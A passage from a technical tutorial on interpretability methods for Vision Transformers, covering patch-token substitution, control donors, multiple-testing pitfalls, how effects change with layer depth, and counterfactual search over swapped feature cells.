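The other tabby's face still shows a cat, so its shift of 0.2 estimates how much the swap itself disturbs the network. The empty sofa also removes the cat evidence, which accounts for an estimated 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. The teapot adds an object that belongs to neither class, which accounts for 1.6 − 1.3 = 0.3. The remaining 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8, a third of the total, is specific to the muzzle. The separate logits support this reading. From the teapot to the muzzle, the dog logit rises by 0.7 and the cat logit falls by 0.1, while from the tabby to the sofa nearly all the change is in the cat logit.

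The subtraction assumes that these contributions add up, but they may not, just as the effects of several patches may not. The result also depends on the particular teapot and tabby, so the researcher should average over several donors of each kind. All donors should come from the target position in the grid, because Mannes and colleagues found that classifiers use the position information in a token. If the muzzle came from another position and the controls did not, some of the 0.8 could be an effect of position.

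An unrelated donor can have almost no effect even when the matched donor has a large one. Huang (2026), in *LOCUS*, studied a model that generates images one token at a time from a text prompt. Copying the internal states for all the image tokens from a "red car" run into a "blue car" run changed the car's colour, but donors that differed in some other attribute changed almost nothing. The copying itself therefore can't explain the colour change.

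A control can also substitute tokens at a different location. Niu and colleagues studied two models that answer questions about charts. They changed the height of one bar by one tick, then copied image tokens from the original chart into the run on the altered one. Tokens from around the top of the bar, where the charts differed, restored 78% of the original preference between the two answers in one model and 94% in the other. Tokens from the unchanged body of the bar restored 33% and 49%, although there were more than twice as many, so the tokens' location mattered more than their number.

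The body's effect is still far from zero, even though that part of the bar looked the same in both charts. Its tokens may have picked up information from the rest of the image, as the square's token did in the classifier that Huang and Chang trained to count shapes. After several blocks, another tabby's face is no longer a neutral donor, because it also carries information from its own photograph. The shift it causes may include more than disturbance, and subtracting that shift could remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

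*Encoded Early, Used Late* includes a control that replaces the change being tested with a random vector of the same length. In a patch experiment, this would mean adding to the cat token a random vector as long as the difference between the muzzle and cat tokens. This control tests whether any change of that size has the same effect, but a random direction may disturb the network more than a real token would.

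### From random noise to matched images

Early activation patching experiments often altered the input by adding random noise. Zhang and Nanda compared this with matched replacement, such as swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum in a prompt about the landmark's city. After altering the input either way, they restored the original states piece by piece to see which ones brought back the original answer. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the MLP outputs after noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. The peak was hardly visible with matched replacements, and the peaks with noise were two to five times as high as those with replacements.

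The behavior of attention heads in GPT-2 small may explain this. On ordinary sentences, the heads that copy the correct name gave it an average attention weight of 0.58. Matched replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the roles of the two names. After noise was added, the heads gave one name a weight of 0.26 and the other 0.21, so the noise had disrupted how the heads normally work as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never encountered in training, but they call their evidence tentative. They also found arithmetic tasks in which matched replacement gave the sharper peak.

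*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* applied the idea to images using "semantic image pairs", which differ in one property, such as the puppy and the goat, a modern and an ancient building, or a happy and an angry face. In BLIP and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about images, these pairs highlighted MLPs in the middle layers, while noise highlighted only those in the last layers. The researchers regard the pairs as more reliable, partly because studies of language models had also found the middle layers important. This support is indirect, since nobody had independently established which layers matter in BLIP or LLaVA. *V-SEAM* (2025) later extended the approach by editing attributes, objects or relations in a picture. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, adding enough to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance.

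*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* also tested pairs made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can repaint part of a photograph. The results were much like those from the photographed pairs, though the generator sometimes introduced flaws such as extra fingers. Repainting would suit patch substitution well because the rest of the image can be kept the same. If a generator turns the cat into a collie and the researcher copies the original pixels back everywhere else, the sofa is identical in both images. Swapping a sofa patch at the input therefore can't change anything, so any effect from swapping it after block 6 must come from information about the animal that has reached the sofa token.

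### Picking the largest of 2,352 effects

Substituting one muzzle token at all 196 positions and 12 depths produces 2,352 effects. Each effect is exact for this photograph and this muzzle, because running the network again gives the same result. But researchers usually want to draw conclusions about collie muzzles in general, and another muzzle will give a somewhat different map, so the largest effect from one muzzle is not enough to show which position matters.

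Suppose no position really matters and normalised effects vary from donor to donor around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 2,352 independent effects would then be about 0.35 on average. A second muzzle at the same position would have an expected effect of zero. About 107 effects would be more than two standard deviations from the mean, the threshold that Zhang and Nanda used for attention heads. Neighbouring patches and layers give similar results, so measured effects aren't independent and these figures would differ, but the largest effect would still be an overestimate.

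*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper demonstrates the same error on a language model with random weights, where some internal measurements appeared significantly related to whether film reviews were positive or negative. Correcting for multiple tests would remove this false result. With 2,352 tests, the simplest correction lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.00002, which a researcher can't reach with only a handful of donors.

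Splitting the data is more practical. Niu and colleagues chose which layers to intervene on using 100 questions, then measured the effects on 400 others about different charts. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls choosing and testing on the same data circular analysis, or "double dipping". For a claim about one cat photograph, the researcher could use ten muzzles to find the position with the strongest effect, then measure the effect there with ten new muzzles. A claim about cats in general requires new cat photographs as well. Niu and colleagues also calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole charts, because several questions about one chart aren't independent. Several muzzle patches from one collie photograph aren't independent either.

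Velmurugan's study revealed another trap, which arises when a researcher compares many pairs. To test whether the output follows the donor, one might correlate the shift, $m_{substituted} - m_{recipient}$, with the gap, $m_{donor} - m_{recipient}$. Both contain the recipient's score, so they can be correlated even if the researcher matches each run with the wrong donor's score. Velmurugan's first method, based on subtraction, failed a test with shuffled donors for this reason. The replacement was a regression that treats the two scores separately:

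$$m_{substituted} = \alpha + \beta\, m_{donor} + \gamma\, m_{recipient} + \text{error}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ measures how closely the output follows the donor, and $\gamma$ measures how closely it still follows the recipient. When a state was replaced halfway through a 70-billion-parameter language model, $\beta$ was 0.773 and $\gamma$ was 0.189. With shuffled donors, $\beta$ was close to zero.

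### Averaging over images

Averaging over photographs reduces the influence of any single one, but averaging by patch position combines patches that show different things. Suppose the cat's face covers position 46 in two of 20 photographs. If replacing the token there shifts the logit difference by 2.4 in those two and doesn't change it in the other 18, the average is 0.24, and the face seems to matter very little. Averages can also show a pattern that comes mostly from how the photographs were framed. If most photographers put the animal in the middle, the map will have a bright centre whether or not the classifier gives central patches any special weight.

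Haklay, Orgad and colleagues describe two such distortions in language models in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). Effects with opposite signs at different positions can cancel out, and weak effects at many positions can add up to more than a strong effect at one. When they ranked the connections inside GPT-2 small by importance, allowing opposite signs to cancel replaced 17.1% of the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data. They address these distortions by grouping words by their role in the sentence, so that the subject of one sentence lines up with the subject of another wherever it appears.

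For photographs, the researcher can label each patch by what it shows, such as face, flank or background, and average the results within each label. When Huang moved an object from the top of the picture to the centre in Huang's image generator, the rows of tokens needed to set its colour moved down with it. Averaging by row would have mixed the two results, but averaging over the object's tokens would have kept the effect visible.

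## How the effect changes with layer depth

The same muzzle token can shift a prediction strongly when swapped in after block 3 but hardly at all when swapped in after block 11. Some of this decline follows directly from how the network reads out its answer, so researchers can predict it before running an experiment.

### What follows from the readout

When the model predicts the class from the class token, replacing a patch token after block 12 does not change the prediction. Replacing one between the attention step and the MLP of block 12 has no effect either, because the MLP processes each token separately. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) point out in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* that the class token can therefore use only what the MLPs up to block 11 have added to the patch tokens.

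Replacing the token just before block 12 leaves one route open, the class token's attention to it. Let $\alpha_j$ be the weight that the class token gives to token $j$ in one attention head, with a tilde for values after the substitution. Replacing token $i$ changes that head's result by

$$\Delta a = \tilde\alpha_i \tilde v_i - \alpha_i v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (\tilde\alpha_j - \alpha_j)\, v_j$$

Suppose $\alpha_i$ is 0.02, about four times what an even spread over 197 tokens would give, and the muzzle's key receives the same weight as the key it replaces. The sum then vanishes, leaving 2% of the difference between the two value vectors. If adding that whole difference to the class token would raise the dog-minus-cat logit difference by 10, the substitution raises it by about 0.2, which changes very little in a photograph where the cat logit is 3 higher than the dog logit. The figure is approximate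 because the class token still passes through an MLP and a normalisation. If the muzzle's key instead raises the attention score by 1, the softmax increases the weight from 0.02 to about 0.053 and shrinks all the others by about 3%.

With two blocks remaining, the class token can attend to the muzzle in both block 11 and block 12. Other patch tokens can also take in the muzzle's content in block 11 and pass it to the class token in block 12. If each of these tokens gives the muzzle a weight of 0.02, and the class token gives them a combined weight of 0.9, this indirect route has a total weight of 0.018, nearly as much as the direct one. Learned matrices transform the content at each step, so these weights are only a rough guide to influence. Still, each additional block adds more routes, which is one reason to expect larger effects from earlier substitutions.

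When the head reads the average of $N$ patch tokens, a replacement after the last block changes the average by $(\tilde z_i - z_i)/N$ and the logit of class $c$ by

$$\Delta s_c = \frac{w_c \cdot (\tilde z_i - z_i)}{N}$$

where $w_c$ is the head's row of weights for that class, assuming that any normalisation comes before the averaging. If the cat token alone would score −12 for dog minus cat and the muzzle token +12, the shift is 24/196, or about 0.12. Closing a gap of 3 would take 25 such replacements. A researcher could easily mistake 0.12 for no effect, although it is small mainly because of the division by 196.

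The last block can still carry a lot of evidence to the class token when all the patches contribute. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* kept the class token out of the first 11 blocks of a ViT-B/16, then gave block 12 a class token computed without any image. The network still classified 78.61% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. In an ordinary run, however, the class token has already collected information before it enters block 12. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) used interpretable substitutes for a network's MLPs to estimate what each layer contributes. The final class token drew on many layers, whereas patch tokens depended mostly on their own layer. Evidence from the cat's face may therefore have reached the class token by block 9 or 10. Replacing the face's token after block 11 would then do almost nothing,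 even if the face had decided the prediction.

### Six substitutions in a counting network

Huang and Chang measured how influence shifts between tokens, layer by layer, in their shape-counting network. They started with a ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet, which has 12 blocks and 32×32-pixel patches. They fine-tuned it on images from a synthetic set of 1,000, with 100 images for each count from one to ten shapes. A square fills one patch and a rectangle fills three. The head treats each count as a class, so the logit of "2" minus the logit of "1" can be used in the same way as the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "cat". After fine-tuning, the network counted the shapes correctly in every training and test image.

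Between their pair of images, one with both shapes and one with only the square, they made six substitutions and repeated each one at every layer:

| Tokens replaced | Donor image | Recipient image | Change in count | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty patches, by the rectangle | Two shapes | Square only | 1 to 2 | Early layers |
| Rectangle, by empty patches | Square only | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Early layers |
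| Square | Two shapes | Square only | 1 to 2 | Middle layers |
| Square | Square only | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Middle layers |
| Class token | Two shapes | Square only | 1 to 2 | Last layers |
| Class token | Square only | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Last layers |

Adding or removing the rectangle by replacing its tokens changes the predicted count only while the network still depends on those tokens. The square's token is identical in both images at the input, so swapping it there has no effect. By the middle layers, the rest of each image has made the two versions of the token differ, and swapping them changes the predicted count to match the donor image. In the last layers, only replacing the class token changes the prediction.

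The effect of the square's token might suggest that each object token in the middle layers holds the image's total count. Huang and Chang's tests with three and four shapes don't support this. They tested 20 pairs of images in all and report that the same general patterns held. These are the cases they describe in detail, with blocks counted from 1:

| Donor image | Recipient image | Tokens copied | Effect on count | Blocks |
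|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 2 squares | 2 squares | Both squares | 2 to 3 | 7–10 |
| Rectangle, 2 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 1 to 2 | 8–9 |
| Rectangle, 2 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle, 1 square | 1 to 2 | Not given |
| Rectangle, 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 1 to 2 | 7–9 |
| Rectangle, 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle, 1 square | 1 to 3 | 7–8 |
| Rectangle, 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle, 2 squares | Never reaches 4 | – |

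In the four-shape image, the effects also wore off. Copying the rectangle and one square gave a count of 3 at blocks 7 and 8, 2 at block 9, and 1 from block 10 onwards.

When Huang and Chang copied only shapes that were already in the recipient, the count always rose by exactly one, whether the donor had one extra shape or three. They conclude that object tokens in the middle layers hold inaccurate information about the total. Another possible explanation is that the class token and the background tokens still come from a run with the lower count, so the result could be a compromise between evidence from the two runs even if the copied tokens were accurate. Replacing the background tokens as well would help distinguish these explanations.

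Huang and Chang also trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers, to predict the total count from a token's vector. They trained separate probes on object, class and background tokens. All the probes did poorly in the early layers. In the middle layers, accuracy on the class token rose sharply to over 90%, while accuracy on object tokens increased more slowly and passed 90% only in the last layers.

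Probing and substitution therefore give different results for where the count is. In the middle layers, a probe can read the count from the class token, but replacing that token doesn't change the model's answer. Replacing an object token does change the answer, although a probe recovers the count from that token much less reliably. In the last layers, a probe can read the count almost perfectly from the object tokens, but replacing them doesn't affect the answer.

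Huang and Chang's preliminary explanation is that attention is still moving information from object tokens into the class token in the middle layers. If a researcher replaces the class token there, later blocks add the recipient's evidence to it again and may undo the change. Under this explanation, the transfer has finished by the last layers, so the contents of the object tokens no longer matter. Researchers could test this by blocking the class token's attention to the object tokens in selected layers and seeing when the count stops changing.

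These results may not fully apply to photographs, because they come from one trained network and from shapes that fit the patch grid exactly. Counting also differs from naming an object. No single patch can show that an image contains three shapes, so the network has to combine information from several places, whereas a cat's face is strong evidence for "cat" by itself. A network that names objects may therefore store less context in its object tokens, or stop depending on them at a different depth.

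### What a token contains and what the network uses

Probes and substitutions can also disagree in ordinary classifiers. In an extreme example, *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* reports 75.75% accuracy for single patch tokens at the end of a ViT-B/16. The researchers applied the network's own classification head to these tokens without retraining, so the class information was in a form the head could use, even though the head never receives these tokens during normal classification.

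Vilas and colleagues tested whether probes can identify the tokens that are relevant to the network's decision. They trained a linear probe for every token position and layer of a ViT-B/32, using ten images per class. They then removed tokens in order of how clearly the probes found the correct class in them, and measured the network's accuracy after each removal. In some of the inner layers, the probes recovered the class more accurately than the network's own head did, but their scores did not significantly predict which tokens were relevant.

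*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in language models. The researchers took probes that distinguish truthful from deceptive answers, split the model's internal states into features, and intervened on groups of these features. Many features with a large weight in the probe were mainly readouts and had little effect on the model's behaviour.

Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing layers for substitution. Conversely, Huang and Chang note that substitution identifies influential tokens but doesn't show whether they carry reliable information about the answer or only an intermediate signal that later layers need.

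### What patch tokens represent at each depth

A patch token from a dog's muzzle may contribute little more than fur and a dark curve if it comes from an early layer, but may contribute the class "Border collie" if it comes from a late one. Applying the classification head to a token at every layer, as if it were the final class token, gives an estimate of what the token represents. Vilas and colleagues did this for seven Vision Transformers on about five images per ImageNet class. They called a token class-identifiable if the correct class had the highest logit. By the last block, 67.04% of patch tokens were class-identifiable in a ViT-B/16 and 60.73% in a ViT-B/32. Only 52.09% were in a network that averages its patch tokens, even though that network's head uses them.

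In every network, patch tokens aligned more closely with the correct class as depth increased. This alignment appeared in earlier layers for tokens on the object than for tokens on the background, but both scored highly in the deepest blocks. Most of this class information depends on attention between patches. When Vilas and colleagues blocked all such attention in the ViT-B/32, the share of class-identifiable tokens fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Blocking the patch tokens' attention to the class token made no difference.

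Background tokens can receive class information from the object, or the network may have learned to associate the background itself with the class. To separate these possibilities, Vilas and colleagues deleted the object's tokens at the input. The share of background tokens that identified the correct class fell from 56.24% to 38.68%, so much of the background's class information didn't depend on the object. In the cat photograph, replacing the sofa patch at the input tests the sofa's own contribution. If replacing it affects the prediction only in later layers, the sofa token more likely carries information from the cat.

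Shi and colleagues provide evidence that long-range attention helps spread this information. They measured how often the patch token most similar to the class token fell inside the object's bounding box. In a small Vision Transformer with ordinary attention, this happened in 50.1% of images. When they trained the network with attention restricted to local windows in every layer, it happened in 59.8%, but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%.

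The classification head can detect only classes, but early tokens mostly represent simpler things. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find individual features in the residual stream and had people label 6,600 of them, 200 per layer in each of three networks. Early features responded to colours, lines and other patterns within a patch. One detected L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner fitted within a single patch. In layer 5, counting from 0, a feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals. Features for whole objects became common in later layers. People found middle-layer features the hardest to interpret, such as those for the space between two objects or a vanishing point.

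Kim and colleagues also traced how a ViT-B/16 recognised a Granny Smith apple. The most important features responded to green in layers 0 to 5, to round shapes by layer 6 and to round fruit by layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9 and remained through the last layer. If the same holds for substitution, a token taken from this apple in an early layer would mostly contribute "green", and might support "cucumber" as much as "Granny Smith". The evidence is limited because it comes from one photograph and the method estimates each feature's importance from gradients. The method also averages over all tokens, so it doesn't show which patch carried which feature.

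In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024), Joseph found a similar progression in a cat photograph by applying the classification head to a network's internal states layer by layer. The readout was "dog" just before block 9 and changed to "cat" only before block 10. A cat-to-dog substitution just before block 9 could be misleading, because the head may already read the recipient's own token as dog-like. A researcher might see only a small shift and conclude that the patch was unimportant, when the network had not yet separated the two animals at that position.

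This kind of readout can mislead, however, because the head was trained on final class tokens, and the remaining blocks may use an intermediate vector quite differently. A readout of "dog" before block 9 could mean that the token represents a furry animal and that the head favours dogs because many of its classes are dog breeds. Joseph suggests training a separate readout for each layer to check such results. Substitution avoids the problem by letting the remaining blocks process the token as usual.

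Joseph's readout from the last layer also followed the objects in the picture. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, cat patches gave "cat" and toilet patches gave "toilet". This seems to conflict with the claim in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* that all final tokens hold roughly the same information. The measurements differ, and the networks may too. An average over ImageNet, where each image has one label, can be high even if tokens represent different objects in scenes that contain two. In a photograph with both a cat and a dog, the late tokens may not all represent the same class.

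Some information also fades in later layers. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained probes on a ViT-B/16 to detect object boundaries and to estimate each patch's distance from the camera. The boundary score peaked at 0.833 after block 5 and fell to 0.617 after block 12. The distance error rose from a low of 0.875 metres to 0.992 metres after block 12. Sanghavi reports that distance estimates peak two or three layers later than boundary detection, but the reported distance error is the same after blocks 5 and 8, so the evidence for a delay is weak.

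Sanghavi then replaced only the part of each token that the distance probe relied on with its value from another image, and tracked the probe's estimates in later layers. When the change was made in a middle layer, 76% of the effect remained one layer later, but when it was made in an early layer, less than 5% remained within two layers. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer from the rest of the token. Replacing the entire token would also replace the information used to recompute distance, so the effect of a full substitution should last longer. Sanghavi measured the probe's estimates, not the predicted class, but the results show that the effect of an early change can fade well before the readout.

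### When a region stops controlling the prediction

*Inference Dynamics* measured how deep in the network a substitution still works on photographs. It used two image sets in which classifiers tend to rely on something other than the object. Waterbirds pairs types of bird with land or water backgrounds, and UrbanCars combines cars with typical scenes and nearby objects. For each image, the researchers made a version without the background or extra object. They then copied that version's tokens for the removed region into the original run, at the input and after each of the 12 blocks of a ViT-B/16.

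Their score is the normalised effect on the logit of the originally predicted class, so 1 means the substitution lowered that logit as much as editing the photograph did. They considered the region to have lost control once the score was 0.2 or lower at three consecutive depths, so that a single low value would not count as a permanent loss.

This happened in 93.1% of the Waterbirds pairs and 89.4% of the UrbanCars pairs. The median depth was 57% of the way through the network for Waterbirds and 62% for UrbanCars, or roughly block 7 in both cases. The middle half of the pairs ranged from about block 6 to block 8 for Waterbirds and from about block 6 or 7 to block 8 or 9 for UrbanCars.

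Information about the background usually spread to tokens outside the background region before substituting the region's tokens stopped working. To measure the spread, the researchers calculated what share of the total difference between the two runs' tokens was inside the region. This share declined before the substitution stopped working in 88.5% of Waterbirds pairs and 82.9% of UrbanCars pairs. For a few blocks, then, other tokens already contain traces of the background, but replacing the background's own tokens still removes most of its effect, presumably because later blocks still draw on those tokens.

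These depths may not apply to a single muzzle patch. The researchers replaced every token in the region, often a whole background, and kept only cases where removing the region from the photograph lowered the logit by at least 0.5. Replacing one token usually has a smaller effect, which could become too small to detect at an earlier layer.

Models that answer questions about images show a similar transition, although they read their answer from the last text token instead of a class token. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* reports that, in experiments with two coloured squares, swapping visual tokens changed the answer up to about layer 24 of the language model. The researchers conclude that the last token had received all the information it needed by then.

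### Choosing and reporting layers

The best layer for a substitution depends on what the researcher wants to know. Substituting a token at the input is enough to find out what the network would predict if a patch showed something else. The researcher needs substitutions at a series of depths to find out how far into the network the prediction still depends on the token at that position. Substituting at a single late layer works poorly for both purposes.

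With a class-token readout, the series can stop at block 11. Including block 12 is still a useful check on the code, because any effect there must be an error. With an average-pooling readout, the series should include block 12, and the formula for $\Delta s_c$ predicts the result there.

Running the same series for the class token helps. If the muzzle's effect declines as the class token's effect rises, the evidence has probably moved from one to the other. If both effects are small at some depth, information in the other patch tokens may be keeping the prediction stable. The researcher can test this by replacing all the background tokens at that depth. Another useful series, based on Huang and Chang's swap of the square, uses a donor token that shows the same object in a different scene. At any depth where that swap has an effect, the researcher can no longer attribute the muzzle's effect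 to the muzzle alone.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how to limit the computation such checks require. The researchers replaced the state of the last text token at each of a language model's 36 layers separately, and then across four longer ranges of layers. For a check with unrelated donor images, which took more computation, they used only 12 image pairs and six representative layers. Results from combined layers should be kept separate from those for single layers.

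Averaging over photographs can hide how suddenly the effect disappears. Suppose a substitution works perfectly up to block 5 in half of the photographs and up to block 9 in the other half, and does nothing afterwards. The average effect from block 6 to block 9 is then 0.5, although no single photograph has an effect of 0.5. Showing the individual curves, or the distribution of depths at which they fall below a threshold, avoids this. *Inference Dynamics* also found a practical benefit in treating images separately. The researchers trained a module to remove the influence of misleading backgrounds and tested it on the combination of bird and background that was hardest for the classifier. Averaged over a ViT-B/16 and a convolutional network, accuracy was 93.8% when the correction depth depended on the image and 91.4% with the best fixed depth.

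Reports should also define their layer numbers precisely. Huang and Chang count blocks from 0, so their layer 8 is the ninth block. Sanghavi's layer 0 is the input embedding, so layer 8 is the output of the eighth block. Joseph's layer numbers refer to the state before a block. A description such as "after block 8, counting from 1, before any further normalisation" is unambiguous. To compare networks of different sizes, the researcher can add the fraction of blocks completed, which is 8/12 after block 8 of a ViT-B/16 and 16/24 after block 16 of a ViT-L/16.

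## Replacing several patches: redundancy, interaction and search

The effects of single substitutions do not add up when patches duplicate each other's evidence or affect the prediction only in combination. In those cases, a researcher cannot predict the effect of replacing a group of patches by measuring each patch separately and summing the results.

### Redundant patches and patches that work together

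Suppose that the cat's ear and striped flank form an OR gate in one photograph, so that either is enough for the network to recognise a tabby, and an AND gate in another, darker photograph, where the network needs both. A researcher overwrites the two tokens with tokens from an empty sofa, separately and then together, and records how far the cat logit falls:

| Tokens replaced | Either part is enough | Both parts are necessary |
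|---|---|---|
| Ear | 0 | 4 |
| Flank | 0 | 4 |
| Ear and flank | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction | 4 | −4 |

The interaction between patches $A$ and $B$ is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

Here $\Delta$ is the fall in the logit, so the interaction is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 in the first photograph and 4 − 4 − 4 = −4 in the second. It is zero when the effects add up. A map of single-patch effects misrepresents both photographs. In the first, it shows zero at the ear and the flank, although the cat logit falls by 4 when both are replaced. In the second, it gives each patch a score of 4, or 8 in total, although replacing both lowers the logit by only 4.

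An interaction can also come from the choice of measure. Suppose a network has only two classes, the cat logit is 4 higher than the dog logit, and the ear and flank each contribute 2 to that difference independently. Replacing either patch lowers the probability of cat from 98.2% to 88.1%, and replacing both lowers it to 50%. The interaction is zero in logits but 48.2 − 10.1 − 10.1 = 28 percentage points in probability, purely because of the softmax.

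Redundancy also depends on the layer at which the tokens are replaced. At the input, two patches are redundant only if the pixels of both support the class. After several blocks, two tokens can also be redundant because attention has copied information from one to the other. If the ear and a patch of sofa don't interact at the input but do after block 6, copying is probably the reason.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, measured redundancy in real photographs. They divided 5,000 ImageNet images into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for the smallest sets of cells that kept at least 90% of the original class probability when everything else was blurred. For DeiT-S, a small Vision Transformer, each image had an average of 8.95 such sets, with an average of 7.72 cells per set. Nine separate sets of that size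 would fill about 70 cells, but the grid has only 49, so many of the sets must overlap. Even so, the model could usually recognise the object from several different sets of cells, and it typically needed more than one cell to do so.

Jiang and colleagues then removed cells from these sets and counted how many of the smaller sets still kept at least half of the original probability. The average was 2,408 per image for DeiT-S, but only 468 for a version of DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network. Some of this gap comes from set size, since eight cells have many more subsets than six. The researchers conclude that ordinary transformers tend to lose confidence gradually as parts disappear, while the imitating version behaves more like a set of AND and OR gates. Real classifiers therefore often fall between the two cases in the table. The study blurred pixels rather than substituting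 tokens, so it measured redundancy in the image, not in the tokens of later layers.

### Searching for the smallest change

When replacing one patch token doesn't change the class, researchers can search for the smallest set of replacements that does. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presented such a search for convolutional networks, before Vision Transformers existed. These networks pass small learned filters over an image to produce a grid of feature vectors. Each cell of the grid describes one region, so researchers can swap cells between images much as they would swap patch tokens.

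Goyal and colleagues call the recipient the query image and the donor the distractor image. Let $z(R)$ and $z(D)$ be their feature grids, written as matrices with one row per cell. The altered grid is

$$z^* = (1 - a) \circ z(R) + a \circ P\,z(D)$$

The gating vector $a$ has one entry per cell, which is 1 if the search replaces that cell and 0 if it keeps it. The permutation matrix $P$ determines which donor cell goes in each place. The operation $\circ$ multiplies each row by its entry in $a$. With three cells, for example, $a = (0, 1, 0)$ and a second row of $P$ equal to $(0, 0, 1)$ put the donor's third cell in the recipient's second place. The goal is to find an $a$ and a $P$ that make the network predict the donor's class, with as few ones in $a$ as possible.

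There are far too many combinations to test them all, so Goyal and colleagues used a greedy search:

1. Try every donor cell in every place in the recipient, and compute the probability of the donor's class each time.
2. Keep the one replacement that raises this probability the most.
3. Search again for the best additional replacement, and continue until the predicted class changes.

They also tested a faster version, called a continuous relaxation. It gives every cell a fractional weight, with the weights adding up to one, instead of choosing one recipient cell and one donor cell. Gradient descent improves these weights, and a penalty pushes them towards 0 or 1 so that the result is close to a real swap. On photographs of birds, this method found the same replacement as the exhaustive search in 79.98% of cases. On average, it reached 92% of the exhaustive search's donor-class probability.

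The bird classifier had a 7 × 7 grid and distinguished 200 species. Changing its prediction to a randomly chosen species took an average of 7.4 replacements, and changing it to a similar species took 5.3, about a tenth of the grid. The best first replacement was in the same place in the recipient 78% of the time when only the donor photograph changed, but 42% of the time when the donor species changed. A result from one donor photograph may therefore hold for others of the same species, but a new rival class requires a new search.

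Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted regions help people learn to tell birds apart. In each session, a participant learned two species from nine training images and then classified five test images from memory. After a mistake in training, one group saw the regions that the search had picked out, another saw a heat map from the attribution method Grad-CAM, and a third learned only that the answer was wrong. The 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, scored 78.77% with the search results, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 71.09% without an explanation. The advantage of the search results was significant at the 87% confidence level against no explanation and at 51% against Grad-CAM, both below the usual 95% standard. Even a clear result would have shown only that the regions are useful to people, not that the classifier depends on them.

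### Swapping a wing for a wing

The search maximises the probability of the donor's class without regard to what the cells show. In one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, it replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) changed the search to favour swaps between matching parts, so that it would be less likely to replace a wing with a head.

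They used a second network, trained without labels, whose feature vectors tend to be similar for the same body part. If $u_i(R)$ and $u_j(D)$ are its vectors for recipient cell $i$ and donor cell $j$, the search now maximises

$$\log p_{donor} + \lambda \log \frac{\exp(u_i(R) \cdot u_j(D)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(u_i(R) \cdot u_k(D)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is high when the donor cell matches the recipient cell better than the donor's other cells do. The constant $\tau$ controls how strict the matching is, and $\lambda$ controls how heavily it is weighted relative to the change in prediction. The bird classifier's own features worked poorly because they separate different kinds of beak, while the search requires features that are similar for all beaks.

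Vandenhende and colleagues also let the search choose from several donor photographs. To limit computation, they tested only the 10% of cell pairs that matched best. On the same bird dataset, the share of swaps between the same body part rose from 8.3% to 35.3%, and the average number of replacements fell from 5.5 to 3.9. The average fell because of the additional donors. With a single donor photograph, the matching rule raised it from 5.5 to 6.8, since the rule excludes some of the swaps that affect the classifier most.

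In a teaching experiment with 25 online workers, test accuracy was 80.5% with the new explanations and 76.7% with Goyal and colleagues' version. On image pairs chosen because the new method matched parts much better, the accuracies were 82.1% and 64.3%. Matching parts seems to make explanations easier to learn from. But if replacing a head with a pair of legs changes the prediction, that is a fact about the classifier, and possibly an important one, so researchers looking for flaws in a classifier should also run the search without the matching rule.

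### The cost of searching a Vision Transformer

A 7 × 7 grid gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of recipient and donor cells. A ViT-B/16 has 196 patch tokens, which gives 196 × 196 = 38,416 pairs per layer, 16 times as many. Each test is also likely to take longer, because Vandenhende and colleagues swapped cells near the end of their networks, where little computation remains, while a swap after block 3 of a ViT-B/16 requires running the remaining nine blocks.

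At an assumed speed of 1,000 runs per second, finding the best single replacement at one layer takes 38 seconds. A greedy search with five replacements takes a little over three minutes per layer, or about 38 minutes for all 12 layers, which is manageable for one pair of photographs. Testing every combination of two replacements would take over eight days per layer, because there are more than 730 million combinations.

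Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, reduce the number of tests by excluding the background. They outline the object in both images with a segmentation model, consider only cells inside the outlines, and start with the cells that an attribution map scores highest. If the cat covers 60 patches and the collie 70, this leaves 4,200 pairs out of 38,416. However, the search can no longer detect that a classifier relies on the background, so it would miss any reliance on the sofa.

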